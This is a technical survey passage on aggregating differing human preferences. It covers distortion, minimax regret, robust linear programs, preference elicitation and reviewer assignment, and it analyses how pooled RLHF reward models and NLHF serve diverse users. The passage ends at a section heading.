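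Another solution is to compromise between the average and the minimum. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* gives a weight of χ to the worst group's training loss and 1 − χ to the average loss. If an agent weighted the rewards of the 100 people this way, it would choose the second style only if χ were above about 0.99. A power mean with exponent p offers a similar compromise, and *Projection Optimization* (2025) shows that MaxMin-RLHF is the limiting case as p goes to minus infinity. In the example, the second style wins only when p is below about −48, so even an agent that strongly favours the worse-off can reject it.

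*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses power means to decide whose feedback to collect. It proves that when the exponent p is sufficiently negative, welfare leads to the same max-min allocation whether or not groups are weighted by size.

How much weight to give the worst-off person is a question about values. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists max-min welfare, population weighting, equal weighting and consensus as rules that express different priorities. It suggests that high-stakes choices between them may require public participation or institutional approval. Such a process would also have to deal with people who exaggerate. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe an unsolved problem, which is how to protect minorities without letting anyone manipulate the models that represent them. The insincere dissenter described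 by Kleine Buening and colleagues shows how much influence one person can gain when the lowest reported welfare decides the outcome.

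## Computing the choice and deciding what to ask

An agent that follows one of the worst-case rules has to check its choice against every profile in the plausible set, and there are usually infinitely many. To minimize distortion, for example, it looks for a lottery x and the largest number β for which

W(x, u) ≥ β × W*(u) at every plausible profile u.

The distortion is then 1/β. Both sides of each constraint are linear in β and in the lottery's probabilities, so this would be an ordinary linear program (a linear objective with linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly) if it didn't have a separate constraint for each profile.

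Ebadian and colleagues describe how the agent can search for violated constraints instead of listing them all. Given a proposed lottery and β, the agent treats each option in turn as the possible best one and finds the plausible profile at which the lottery's welfare falls furthest below β times that option's welfare. With m options, this takes m linear programs in which people's utilities are the unknowns. If no profile violates the constraint, the proposal is valid. Otherwise, the agent uses the profile it found to correct the proposal and searches again. The ellipsoid method, a general algorithm, finishes this process in a reasonable number of rounds, but solving m programs in every round is slow.

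### The linear program for rankings

For rankings with unit-sum utilities, the agent can avoid the search because the worst ratio always occurs at a profile made of corner functions. Let P_i(r) be the probability that the lottery picks one of person i's top r options. At her corner r, her utility for the lottery is P_i(r)/r, and her utility for a rival option y is t_i(y, r)/r, where t_i(y, r) is 1 if y is among her top r and 0 otherwise. The distortion is at most d exactly when, for every rival y,

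Σ_i max over r of (1/r) × [t_i(y, r) − d × P_i(r)] ≤ 0.

Ebadian and colleagues turn this condition into a linear program in four steps:

1. Replace each maximum with a new variable δ(i, y), and require it to be at least as large as each of the m values inside the maximum.
2. For every rival y, require the sum of δ(i, y) over all people to be at most 0.
3. Remove the product of d and the probabilities, which are both unknown. To do this, define q_x = d × p_x for each option x, where p_x is its probability. The product d × P_i(r) then becomes Q_i(r), the sum of q over person i's top r options.
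4. Minimize the sum of all the q_x. Because the probabilities add up to 1, this sum equals d. Dividing each q_x by the sum gives the probabilities.

The five-person example, where three people rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, is small enough to solve by hand. Everyone prefers b to c, so q_c can be 0. Option a does best against the lottery when the three people care only about a and the other two are indifferent. Option b does best when the three are indifferent and the two care only about b. At the optimum both sums equal 0:

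3(1 − q_a) + (2/3)(1 − q_a − q_b) = 0

(1 − q_a − q_b) + 2(1 − q_b) = 0.

The solution is q_a = 27/31 and q_b = 22/31. Dividing each by their sum, 49/31 (about 1.58), gives probabilities of 27/49 and 22/49, the same lottery as before.

With n people, step 1 has m inequalities for each person and rival, or nm² in total. Ebadian and colleagues reduce this to a small multiple of nm. Suppose person i ranks the rival y in place k. At her corners with r < k, the value inside the maximum is −Q_i(r)/r, which is the same for every rival she ranks below place r. At her other corners, it is (1 − Q_i(r))/r. For each person, the program can therefore store two running maximums, one from the top of her ranking down and one from the bottom up, and use only two inequalities per rival.

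The older program, by Boutilier and colleagues, starts from the search for the worst profile, which multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown utilities. It avoids this product by replacing the search with its dual. Every linear minimization has a dual, which is a linear maximization with the same optimal value, and any solution that meets the dual's constraints proves a lower bound on the minimum. The utilities don't appear in the dual, so nothing multiplies the probabilities, and the agent can search for a lottery and the proof of its guarantee at the same time. The program needs a separate dual for each of the m rivals, so it has about nm² variables and as many constraints. For 1,000 people and 50 options, that is about 2.5 million of each.

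Ebadian and colleagues ran both programs on 7,742 collections of rankings from PrefLib, a library of real preference data. The median time was 0.84 seconds for the new program and 52 seconds for the old one. In 99% of cases, the new program took at most 22 seconds per case and the old one at most 29 minutes. The old program was faster only on some small simulated cases in which people's preferences follow a single line, such as left to right.

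Minimax regret needs no substitution because person i's contribution to the regret against a rival y, (1/r) × [t_i(y, r) − P_i(r)], is already linear in the probabilities. The agent minimizes a number R while requiring people's largest contributions to add up to at most R for every rival.

An organization committed to a voting rule may only want to know how bad its outcome could be. The probabilities are then fixed, so it doesn't need a linear program. For any d, it can add up everyone's largest contributions in time proportional to nm. If the sum is positive for some rival, the distortion is above d, and the corners that produce that sum form a profile that proves it. Ebadian and colleagues find the exact distortion by repeating this test at the values of d where someone's worst corner changes.

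### Duality for learned utilities

Sets around learned utilities don't have such convenient corners, so Lobo and colleagues use duality. Suppose a paper needs one reviewer and there are two candidates, whose unknown scores v₁ and v₂ can't be negative. The evidence shows v₁ is at least 0.2 and v₁ + v₂ is at least 1. Choosing candidate 1 guarantees a score of 0.2, and choosing candidate 2 guarantees nothing. Choosing by coin toss guarantees an average of 0.5, because multiplying v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1 by one half gives ½v₁ + ½v₂ ≥ 0.5.

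The same reasoning works for any set defined by linear inequalities. The agent multiplies each inequality by a non-negative weight and adds the results. If no score has a larger coefficient in the sum than its share in the assignment, the sum's right-hand side is a lower bound on the assignment's total score. By duality, the best weights give exactly the worst-case total, so the agent can choose the assignment and the weights in one linear program that maximizes the lower bound. To protect the worst-off group when the groups' sets are independent, it uses separate weights for each group and maximizes the smallest of the bounds.

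If the set is an ellipsoid with centre v̄, shape matrix S and radius ρ, the agent maximizes

φ·v̄ − φᵀSφ/(4τ) − τρ².

Here τ is the weight on the ellipsoid's inequality, and φ is a version of the assignment in which the agent may reduce any share. It may do so because scores can't be negative, so at worst a match with a very uncertain score contributes nothing. For a fixed φ, the best τ is √(φᵀSφ)/(2ρ). For a fixed τ, finding φ is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve routinely. Lobo and colleagues alternate between the two until the answer stops changing. Substituting the best τ into the formula leaves φ·v̄ − ρ√(φᵀSφ), an average minus a multiple of a standard deviation, as in the mean-dispersion formula.

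Maximizing conditional value at risk also becomes a linear program if the agent replaces the distribution with a sample of h profiles. The program maximizes b − (1/α) × Σ y_j, where each y_j must be at least 0 and at least (b − W_j)/h, and W_j is the assignment's welfare at sampled profile j. Lobo and colleagues used 4,000 samples to optimize the worst 1% of cases, so only about 40 samples fall in that 1%.

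Other problems require iterative methods. An agent that combines sources of evidence can end up with several ellipsoids. Duality still produces a single maximization, but Lobo and colleagues solve it by taking many small steps uphill. For a general welfare function such as the product of utilities, the agent has to work in rounds. In each round, it finds the worst profile for its current assignment, changes the assignment to raise welfare at that profile, and moves the result back within the limits on reviewers' workloads. Cousins and colleagues used this method for total welfare, where every round takes two quadratic programs. In the experiments by Lobo and colleagues, the method failed to converge within 1,000 rounds on all three conference datasets when maximizing the welfare of the worst-off group, and on one of them when maximizing total welfare. Alternating between φ and τ was much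 faster on the two datasets for which they compared speeds.

These programs may give a paper half of one reviewer and half of another. Lobo and colleagues interpret such shares as a lottery over whole assignments, each of which respects all the limits. The guarantee then applies to the lottery's average, but the assignment drawn can do worse.

### Choosing the next question

A better algorithm can't raise a guarantee above what the evidence allows, but the agent can often collect more evidence before it acts. Regret can help the agent choose which questions to ask, because the profile that makes an option's regret large also shows which missing facts matter.

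Lu and Boutilier build on this with the current solution strategy. They consider groups that choose a small set of options, where each person's satisfaction is the Borda score of her favourite option in the set. After every answer, the agent finds the set with the smallest maximum regret and the alternative set that produces that regret. It then asks one person to compare two options, choosing the person and pair that could reduce the regret most.

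For example, suppose the agent is choosing one of ten options and knows nothing about one person's preferences. That person might rank the rival first and the agent's current choice last, which adds 9 points to the regret. If she says she prefers the current choice, her contribution falls to −1, but if she says she prefers the rival, it stays at 9. The method selects questions for how much they might reduce the regret, so an unlucky answer can leave it unchanged. Updating the regret takes little computation because it is a sum over people and each answer changes only one person's term.

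Lu and Boutilier simulated groups of 100 people with rankings from two real datasets, one on sushi and one of votes in an Irish constituency. The groups chose three of ten kinds of sushi, or four of nine candidates. The table shows the approximate number of comparisons per person.

| Comparisons per person | Sushi | Irish election |
|---|---|---|
| Regret close to zero | 10 | 8 |
| Regret of zero | 20 | 15 |
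| Regret of zero, with random questions | 25 | 22 |
| Full ranking | 34 | 29 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from less than a third of the comparisons needed for a full ranking. Groups whose members largely agree need even fewer. Finding the set with the lowest regret is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly. Lu and Boutilier add options one at a time, always choosing the one that leaves the lowest regret. This shortcut almost always found the best set in their experiments, and took 6.3 seconds to choose eight of 50 options for 40 people.

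The simulated people never made mistakes, and the regret is measured in Borda scores, which are a guess at people's utilities. In the five-person example, b has 7 Borda points and a has 6, so the method would stop with zero regret and choose b. Under unit-sum normalization, a's total utility could still exceed b's by 3. The savings therefore apply only to finding out what a full set of rankings would have recommended. To learn more than that, the agent has to ask how strong people's preferences are.

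In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) choose the questions that guarantee the best result even if the answers are the least helpful possible. Their main example is a homelessness agency in Los Angeles, where more than 66,000 people were homeless on any given night and about 23,000 housing units became available in a year. The agency's policymakers can say which of two allocation policies they prefer but struggle to say exactly how they weigh efficiency against fairness. The method learns these weights from about ten comparisons, the usual length of such a survey, and then recommends a policy. The utilities it learns are the agency's, so the agency would also have to question the people it serves to learn their preferences.

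The optimization is difficult because the agent's choice of questions determines what it will learn. Operations researchers call this decision-dependent information discovery. In *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (2020), Vayanos and colleagues apply it to recommending a policy for allocating donated kidneys that minimizes the largest possible regret. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and the agent needs a recommendation for each. They prove that the problem is NP-hard in general. If the agent has to fix all of its questions in advance, they write the problem as a linear program in which some variables must be 0 or 1. The program grows exponentially with the number of questions, so they start with a few sets of answers and add others as needed. If the agent can adapt its questions, they re-solve a problem of this kind after each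 answer. They also find that the best questions for worst-case utility differ from the best questions for regret.

### What a question is worth under each rule

Suppose the agent in the five-person example asks each of the three people who rank a first whether her utility for a is at least 1/2 higher than her utility for b. It could ask, "If you had 100 points to divide among the options, would you give a at least 50 more than b?"

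Before the questions, each of the three could prefer a to b by anything from 0 to 1. A "yes" narrows this to between 1/2 and 1, and a "no" to between 0 and 1/2. The other two people still prefer b to a by a total of 0 to 2. If k of the three say yes, a can therefore lead b by at most A = (3 + k)/2, and b can lead a by at most B = (4 − k)/2. The agent minimizes its largest possible regret by choosing a with probability A/(A + B), which makes that regret AB/(A + B). The table shows the best value the agent can reach under each rule, using a different lottery for each.

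| Answers | Probability of a under minimax regret | Largest regret | Distortion | Guaranteed welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 3/5 | 1.20 | 1.58 | 1.67 |
| All three say no | 3/7 | 0.86 | 1.44 | 1.67 |
| One says yes | 4/7 | 0.86 | 1.42 | 1.67 |
| Two say yes | 5/7 | 0.71 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| All three say yes | 6/7 | 0.43 | 1.19 | 2.00 |

Whatever the three people answer, the largest regret falls from 1.2 to at most 0.86, and the distortion falls from 1.58 to at most 1.44. Guaranteed welfare rises only if all three say yes, in which case maximin chooses a outright. If anyone says no, guaranteed welfare stays at 1.67, so an agent that judges the questions by how much they are sure to raise it has no reason to ask them.

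No other question would help such an agent either. John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies if welfare is the sum of utilities, the plausible set is convex, closed and bounded, and the agent can use lotteries. It implies that there is a plausible profile at which no option gives more welfare than the maximin lottery guarantees. In the example, this is the profile of complete indifference, which honest answers will never rule out if it is the true one. Even a question that revealed everyone's exact utilities would therefore have a guaranteed value of zero. But if the agent must choose a single option, its guarantee without questions is only 1, and the three answers raise it to at least 1.17.

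Regret is more useful to an agent that may ask before acting, because it measures what the agent could lose by not knowing people's utilities. An agent that knew every utility would have no regret, so questions can reduce its largest regret by at most its current value. Once that value is less than the utility lost by asking another question, the agent should stop asking and act.

The opposite mistake is to judge questions one at a time. Asking one of the three people is guaranteed to lower the largest regret only to 1.11, and asking two only to 1.00. If each question reduces welfare by 0.1 units, the first isn't worth asking on its own, because it guarantees a regret reduction of only 0.09. Asking all three people reduces welfare by 0.3 but guarantees a regret reduction of 0.34. An agent that looks only one question ahead would never begin, which is a reason to plan the questions together,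 as Vayanos and colleagues do.

Questions are also useful to an agent that uses probabilities. Under the "even" distribution from earlier, with each person's utilities independent of the others', the agent expects a total of 2.06 from either a or b. If it asks the three people and chooses a when at least two say yes, its expected total rises to 2.35. An agent that guards against both this distribution and the "lukewarm" one, where indifference is more likely, can guarantee an expected total of 2.00 without asking. If it asks and chooses a when anyone says yes, it can guarantee 2.22. So a cautious agent can still have a reason to ask, provided that none of the distributions it considers makes it certain that everyone is indifferent.

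All of these gains assume that the answers are accurate. *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret* criticizes the robust approach because its strong guarantees depend on very strong assumptions and because it cannot include uncertain information. Vayanos and colleagues partly address this problem by allowing a limited amount of error in the answers. In the example, if each person could misjudge the difference between her utilities by up to 0.1, a "yes" would show only that the difference is at least 0.4, and a "no" that it is at most 0.6. The largest regret would then fall to at most 0.95 instead of 0.86.

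An allowance for small errors doesn't protect the agent against deliberate exaggeration. Under minimax regret, each "yes" raises the probability of a by 1/7, so all three people have a reason to say yes however little they prefer a. If they all say yes, the agent chooses a with probability 6/7 and calculates that its regret is at most 0.43. But if the three are actually indifferent and the other two care only about b, the lottery falls short of b by 1.71. That is more than the 1.2 the agent would have risked without asking anything, so it should ask such questions only if it has reason to expect honest answers.

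## What caution costs and what it guarantees

An agent can calculate the distortion of its choice for the rankings it has, but an organization that adopts a voting rule before anyone votes needs a bound on distortion that holds for every possible set of rankings. That bound depends mainly on the number of options, m, and on whether the rule may use lotteries. The bounds below assume unit-sum utilities and measure welfare as the sum of people's utilities.

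### How distortion grows with the number of options

Boutilier and colleagues prove that no lottery rule can keep distortion below the order of √m. Suppose 1,000 people rank 100 options and form ten equal groups, each with a different favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of these favourites a probability of 1/10 or less. Suppose the people in that group care only about their favourite, while everyone else is indifferent among all the options. That favourite then has a total utility of 100 + 900/100 = 109, and every other option has 9. The lottery's expected total is at most 0.1 × 109 + 0.9 × 9 = 19, so its distortion is at least 109/19, or about 5.7.

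With g groups of equal size, the ratio is roughly 1/(1/g + g/m), which reaches its maximum of √m/2 when g = √m. The ratio is lower with fewer groups because the lottery picks the right favourite more often, and lower with more groups because the group that cares is too small to make much difference.

Boutilier and colleagues also give a simple rule that comes close to this limit. The agent tosses a coin to choose between two lotteries. The uniform lottery gives every option the same chance. The harmonic lottery picks each option with a probability proportional to its harmonic score, which is the sum of 1/k points from each person who ranks it in place k. An option in place k can't be worth more than 1/k to that person, because the k − 1 options above it are worth at least as much and her utilities add up to 1. An option's welfare therefore can't exceed its harmonic score. If the best option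 has a high score, the harmonic lottery picks it fairly often. If its score is low, its welfare is low too, so the uniform lottery's guaranteed expected welfare of n/m is a reasonable share of it. Balancing the two cases gives a distortion of at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)), or about 47 for 100 options.

This bound still grows slightly faster than √m. In 2022, *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* closed this gap with a rule whose distortion is on the order of √m for every set of rankings. The linear program finds the lottery with the lowest distortion for each set of rankings, so it has the same guarantee.

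Rules that always name a single winner do much worse. In the earlier case of a group split evenly between a and b, the rejected option can have three times the welfare of the chosen one, and with m options this rises to m + 1 times. Other rankings are worse. Suppose m − 1 options share the first places equally and everyone ranks the remaining option, z, second. Choosing z could produce no welfare, because nobody ranks it first. Any other option is ranked first by only 1/(m − 1) of the group, and everyone else prefers z. The earlier formula for a single option's distortion then gives at least 1 + m(m − 2)/2, which is 4,901 for 100 options. Plurality voting is close to the best possible single-winner rule. Its winner has at least n/m first places, no rival has more, and a rival is worth at most 1/2 to anyone who ranks it lower than first. Its distortion is therefore at most 1 + m²/2, or 5,001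 for 100 options.

### Exact values for short ballots

Bounds of this kind leave out constants, and most elections have few options, so Ebadian and colleagues calculated exact distortions for up to five options. They mainly studied random scoring rules, which give points by position and pick each option with a probability proportional to its points. This is equivalent to drawing one person at random and choosing an option from her ranking, with a fixed probability for each place. Nobody can gain by submitting a false ranking, because a person's ranking affects the outcome only if she is drawn, and a false one then makes the options she prefers less likely.

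Ebadian and colleagues find a rule's exact distortion by searching over all rankings and utilities for groups of any size. Corner functions and symmetry mean they need to consider at most 2^m − 2 types of people for m options, which is 6 types for three options and 30 for five. The unknowns are each type's share of the group. To find the best random scoring rule, they find a candidate rule's worst case, add it to a list, and then find the rule that does best against the whole list. They repeat these steps with the new rule, and this took at most nine rounds.

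| Rule | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any lottery rule | 1.835 | 2.092 | 2.303 |
| Best random scoring rule | 1.870 | 2.188 | 2.474 |
| Random harmonic | 1.987 | 2.354 | 2.682 |
| Random Borda | 2.000 | 2.556 | 3.148 |
| Half uniform, half harmonic | 2.276 | 2.751 | 3.173 |
| Random plurality | 2.155 | 3.000 | 4.000 |
| Best scoring rule without lotteries | 5.5 | 8.333 | 11.418 |

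The exact distortion values change which rule to recommend. Among random scoring rules, the half-and-half rule (Ebadian and colleagues call it the Golden Rule) has the slowest-growing distortion, so it looks best when there are many options. With three to five options, the plain harmonic rule has lower distortion, and with three, even drawing one ballot and taking its first choice does better. The half-and-half rule does badly when people agree. If everyone cares only about the same one of three options, the rule picks that option with probability only 0.44, which gives its full distortion of 2.276.

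The best rule for three options draws one person at random and picks their first, second or third choice with probabilities 0.776, 0.189 and 0.035. It guarantees 53% of the highest possible total, while the best scoring rule without lotteries guarantees 18%. Protecting against false rankings weakens the guarantee only slightly here, because the best random scoring rule is within 2% of the lower limit for three options and within 8% for five.

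These figures describe the least favourable rankings. In the five-person example, the best lottery has a distortion of only 1.58.

### What the same rules do on average

The worst case may also be rare. As noted earlier, the Borda count maximizes expected total utility if each person's utility for each option is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If m + 1 random points are placed on a circle of circumference 1 and the circle is cut open at one of them, the other m points are independent and uniform along the resulting line, like one person's utilities for m options. They divide the line into m + 1 gaps, and by symmetry each gap has an expected length of 1/(m + 1). Expected utility therefore falls by the same amount from each place in a person's ranking to the next, just as Borda points do.

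Borda without lotteries has unlimited distortion. Suppose one person ranks a, b, c, d and another ranks d, b, c, a. Borda chooses b, which has an expected total utility of 1.2, against 1.0 for a or d. But if each person values only their favourite, b gives neither of them any utility, while a or d would give one of them some.

Boutilier and colleagues tested how often such losses occur. They drew 1,000 sets of uniform utilities for each of several group sizes and numbers of options. The best option's total utility was on average less than 1% above that of Borda's choice, and never more than 10% above it. Using 50,699 people's ratings of eight jokes, they then learned a scoring rule from 100 groups of 100 people each and tested it on 406 other groups. The average loss was under 0.9% for the learned rule, Borda and the harmonic rule without lotteries. Borda did slightly better than the learned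 rule, which had somewhat overfitted its training groups.

The options in these tests differ little in total welfare, so a loss below 1% is less impressive than it sounds. With 100 people and uniform utilities, every option's total is near 50. The best of three options is about 5% better than a random one, and the best of 20 is about 11% better. The share of this gap that a rule closes is a more demanding measure. With m options, rankings account for m/(m + 1) of the variance in how much a person likes an option compared with her own average. In large groups, Borda therefore closes √(m/(m + 1)) of the gap, which is 87% for three options and 98% for 20.

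*Optimal Voting* uses this measure and extends the average-case result to other welfare functions. In large groups, the best score for each place is the expected value of a transformed utility, which for Nash welfare is the logarithm of utility. With three options and uniform utilities, the Nash scores are 1, 2/3 and 0, compared with 1, 1/2 and 0 for the sum of utilities, so avoiding last place matters more. When welfare is the minimum utility, the best scoring rule in large groups counts only last places. Concern for the worst-off person therefore moves weight away from first places, while guarding against distortion moves it towards them.

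Lotteries do badly on average. *Optimal Voting* proves that if people's utilities are independent and the distribution treats all options alike, the best random scoring rule is to draw one person and choose her favourite. This helps the person drawn but, on average, does nothing for the others. With 100 people, 20 options and uniformly distributed utilities, the expected total utility is about 50.5, compared with 50 for a random option, about 55.3 for Borda and about 55.4 for the best option. The lottery therefore closes only about 8% of the gap between a random option and the best one.

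Independence is a strong assumption. *Optimal Voting* also simulated people and options as points in space, where people got less utility from options farther away from them. In these simulations, choosing from the drawn person's top few options sometimes did better than choosing her favourite, because an option she ranked lower could suit the group better. In all the simulations, random rules still closed much less of the gap than rules without lotteries.

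### The price of robustness in assigning reviewers

Lobo and colleagues used reviewers' bids on AAMAS papers from 2015, 2016 and 2021 to measure how much welfare is lost to robustness when the agent predicts utilities instead of collecting rankings. In one version of the experiment, they counted "yes" and "maybe" as positive bids and "no" as negative, and predicted the missing bids. In another, they scored the three answers 1, 0.5 and 0.01, and predicted a mean and a variance for each missing score. Each paper needed three reviewers in 2015 and two in the other years, and each reviewer had a workload limit.

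For five random samples of each dataset, they computed six assignments. Three maximized total welfare, each by a different measure: the central estimate, the average over the worst 1% of cases, or the worst case over a set with 70% coverage. The other three used the same measures but maximized the welfare of the worst-off of four groups of papers. They then scored every assignment on all six objectives and divided each score by the best achieved on that objective. The table compares the assignment that maximized the estimated total with the one that maximized the guaranteed total.

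| Data | Estimated total kept by the robust assignment | Guaranteed total reached by the ordinary assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, yes or no | 92% | 0% |
| 2016, yes or no | 91% | 0% |
| 2021, yes or no | 85% | 0% |
| 2015, scores | 86% | 61% |
| 2016, scores | 84% | 47% |
| 2021, scores | 81% | 53% |

On the yes-or-no data, optimizing the average over the worst 1% of cases didn't guarantee a total either. Protecting the worst-off group in the worst case could sacrifice far more estimated welfare than protecting the total. On the 2021 yes-or-no data, the assignment that protected this group kept only 48% of the estimated total, and the estimated welfare of its worst-off group was 32% of the maximum possible.

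Lobo and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants protection against adversarial errors has to optimize for it explicitly. But both columns come from the predictive model, and the experiment doesn't compare the assignments by how reviewers actually bid on the papers they received.

### Where the zero comes from

Coverage of 70% means there is a 70% probability that the true bids are somewhere in the set. It doesn't measure how likely any particular member of the set is, so the zero doesn't imply a sizeable risk that the ordinary assignment fails completely.

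The yes-or-no sets limit the average prediction penalty over all reviewer–paper pairs in a group, including the many pairs that the assignment doesn't use. A simplified example with 100 papers and 50 reviewers shows how much error this allows. For each paper, the model gives ten reviewers a 90% chance of a positive bid and the other 40 a 20% chance. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer, so a negative bid from one of the ten has a penalty of 2.30 and a positive bid has a penalty of 0.11. If the predictions are accurate, the expected penalty for all 50 bids on a paper is about 23.3. The limit in this example equals the expected penalty, with no safety margin.

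An ordinary assignment picks three of the ten promising reviewers. Suppose all three would have bid "no", while the other seven would have bid "yes" and the remaining 40 "no". The penalty is only 16.6, because the predictions for the unused pairs are unusually accurate, which offsets the three errors. The set therefore includes a case in which every assigned reviewer of every paper is unwilling, so the guarantee is zero. If the predictions are right and the bids are independent, the probability that all three assigned reviewers are unwilling is 1 in 1,000 for one paper and 1 in 10³⁰⁰ for all 100.

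Removing the safety margin didn't help in this example, so accepting lower coverage wouldn't have either. The guarantee was zero because the limit on errors allows all of them to fall on the chosen pairs. With the score-based sets, which have a different shape, the ordinary assignment reached about half of the best guarantee.

Lobo and colleagues also allowed the robust assignments to contain fractions, while the ordinary ones had to be whole. Some of the robust assignments' advantage may come from this difference. In the example, sharing a paper's three reviews equally among its ten promising reviewers leaves the estimate at 2.7 positive bids. But the limit allows only about six of the ten to be unwilling, so the guarantee rises from 0 to about 1.2. If a conference then used a lottery to pick a whole assignment of promising reviewers, that assignment, judged on its own, would again have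 a guarantee of zero.

### How large the set should be

A larger set makes the agent favour options with little uncertainty. For an ellipsoid, the worst total is the estimate minus the radius times the standard deviation, as long as no utility reaches a limit such as zero. Suppose an agent has three options.

| Option | Estimated total | Standard deviation | Worst total at radius 1.64 | Worst total at radius 10 |
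|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | 41.8 | 0 |
| B | 48 | 2 | 44.7 | 28 |
| C | 40 | 0.5 | 39.2 | 35 |

The agent chooses A if the radius is below about 0.67, C if it is above about 5.3, and B in between. If the errors are normally distributed, the column for radius 1.64 also shows the total that each option exceeds 95% of the time. Moving from A to B lowers the average total by 2 but raises this 95% figure by 2.9, which many agents would accept. Moving from B to C lowers the average by another 8 and the 95% figure by 5.5. B's total falls below about 41.8 in only 1 case in 1,000, and even 41.8 is higher than C's average. An agent that uses a radius of 10 chooses C, so it does worse than it would with B, both on average and in any bad case that is at all likely.

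An agent can easily end up with such a radius by requiring the set to cover every unknown utility at once. For 100 independent, normally distributed errors, the radius is 10.0 standard deviations for 50% coverage, 10.3 for 70% and 11.2 for 95%. With 5,000 unknown scores, it is about 71 for all three. The radius depends almost entirely on the number of unknowns, so lowering coverage from 95% to 70% makes the agent only slightly less cautious. Lobo and colleagues built their score-based sets this way, from a joint confidence region over all reviewer–paper pairs.

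Covering only the totals the agent has to compare is usually better. A radius of 2.1 is enough to give all three options in the table a valid lower bound with 95% probability, and the agent then chooses B. Even a million candidate assignments would need a radius of only about 5.3.

These smaller radii depend more on the assumed distribution of errors. If B's standard deviation were 8 instead of 2, the total that B exceeds 95% of the time would be 34.8, well below A's. The agent would have given up 2 on average for less protection. The shape of the distribution matters too. When Lobo and colleagues gave the errors a longer tail on the bad side, with the same means and variances, optimizing for the worst 1% of cases became more valuable relative to both the ordinary and the robust assignments.

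Caution can also lower the expected total without raising the guaranteed total. In the five-person example, the uniform lottery has the same guaranteed total as choosing a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 2/3, but its expected total under the "even" distribution is 19% lower.

When some true utilities are known, an agent can test the effect of its caution. Conference organizers could hide some of the known bids, compute an ordinary and a robust assignment without them, and compare the two on the hidden bids. Repeating this for several radii would show how much each radius lowers average welfare and whether it improves the worst observed results.

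## Language models trained on many people's comparisons

When people submit rankings, the unavoidable distortion grows with the number of options. A language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses to a prompt, so a bound that grows this way would guarantee almost nothing. But developers usually train language models on people's comparisons of pairs of responses, and the noise in those comparisons contains some information about how strong each person's preferences are. Pooling comparisons from people who disagree loses much of that information.

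### One reward function for people who differ

The standard reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) treats all the comparisons as if one person had made them. It gives each response a single number, and the developer chooses the numbers that make the comparisons most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this imagined single person a "mythical" user and ask whether a model trained for that user also serves real people well on average.

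Suppose that 10 people in 100 value response x at 1 and response y at 0, while the other 90 value y at 0.048 and x at 0. Suppose also that anyone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 90 people then pick y only about 55% of the time. Response x wins half of all comparisons, so the reward model scores the two responses equally. But the average utility is 0.1 for x and 0.043 for y.

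If x and y swapped places in everyone's utilities, the comparisons would look the same, but y would be the better response. Both populations are in the plausible set, and more comparisons of this kind can't rule out either. The comparisons are the same because the probability of picking a response levels off as the preference for it grows. Each of the ten people has a preference about 21 times as strong as that of each of the 90, but her probability of picking her favourite is only about nine times as far above one half.

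If the developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently, the reward model ranks each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins, which is a version of the Borda count voting rule. An and Du note that developers apply this rule even when they mean to take no position on how to combine people's preferences.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and add a parameter β to the Bradley–Terry model, so that she picks x over y with probability

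1 / (1 + e^(−β[u(x) − u(y)])).

The parameter β, which measures how consistently people choose, was 1 in the earlier version of the model and is about 4.6 in the example with x and y. A language model is in effect a lottery over responses. Its distortion here compares it with the best available lottery when the developer has unlimited comparisons.

If each person makes one comparison and there are many responses, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

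D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

This is close to β/2 when β is large, and about 2.34 when β is 4.6. To prove it, Gölz and colleagues extend the example with x and y to many responses. A small minority cares about only one response, and everyone else slightly prefers every other response to that one. If the minority has the right size, every response wins half of its comparisons against every other. The data then don't show which response the minority wants, although that response's average utility is D times that of any other.

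If each person makes several comparisons, a method might detect the minority from the pattern in each person's answers. But the bound still applies to any method, including RLHF, that gives no more than an average share of the probability to a response that loses to every other response.

The unavoidable distortion rises as people choose more consistently (higher β), from 1.08 at β = 1 to 5.0 at β = 10. More consistent comparisons therefore reveal less about how strongly people feel. If people chose with perfect consistency, each answer would show only which response a person prefers, as a ranking does. Noisier answers reveal more about strength of preference, but the developer needs many more of them.

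Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a distortion of exactly D. It looks for a lottery over responses that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other lottery the developer allows, rather than using a reward for each response. Such a lottery always exists, even if a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, because two players choosing lotteries against each other are in the same position, so neither can have an advantage. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

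The proof that NLHF achieves D replaces the curve in the Bradley–Terry model with straight lines. Take β = 4.6. As the difference between a person's two utilities rises from 0 to 1, her probability of picking the better response rises from 0.5 to 0.99, steeply at first and then more slowly. The curve therefore lies below its tangent at 0, which has a slope of β/4, or 1.149. It lies above the straight line between its two ends, which has a slope of 0.49. Since utilities are never negative, these two lines imply that, whichever response she prefers,

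probability of picking x over y ≤ 1/2 + 1.149 u(x) − 0.49 u(y).

The right-hand side is linear in her utilities, so the same inequality holds for x's overall win rate and the average utilities of x and y. If x wins at least half the time, the average utility of y is at most 1.149/0.49, or about 2.34, times that of x. The same bound holds for lotteries. The NLHF lottery wins at least half the time against every allowed lottery, including the one with the highest average utility, so its distortion is at most about 2.34.

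This guarantees at least 43% of the best achievable average utility, however many responses there are, which Gölz and colleagues consider quite reasonable for a worst case. The guarantee depends on everyone having the same β. If some people answer more carefully than others, it applies instead to an average that gives careful people more weight.

### Why training on rewards can do much worse

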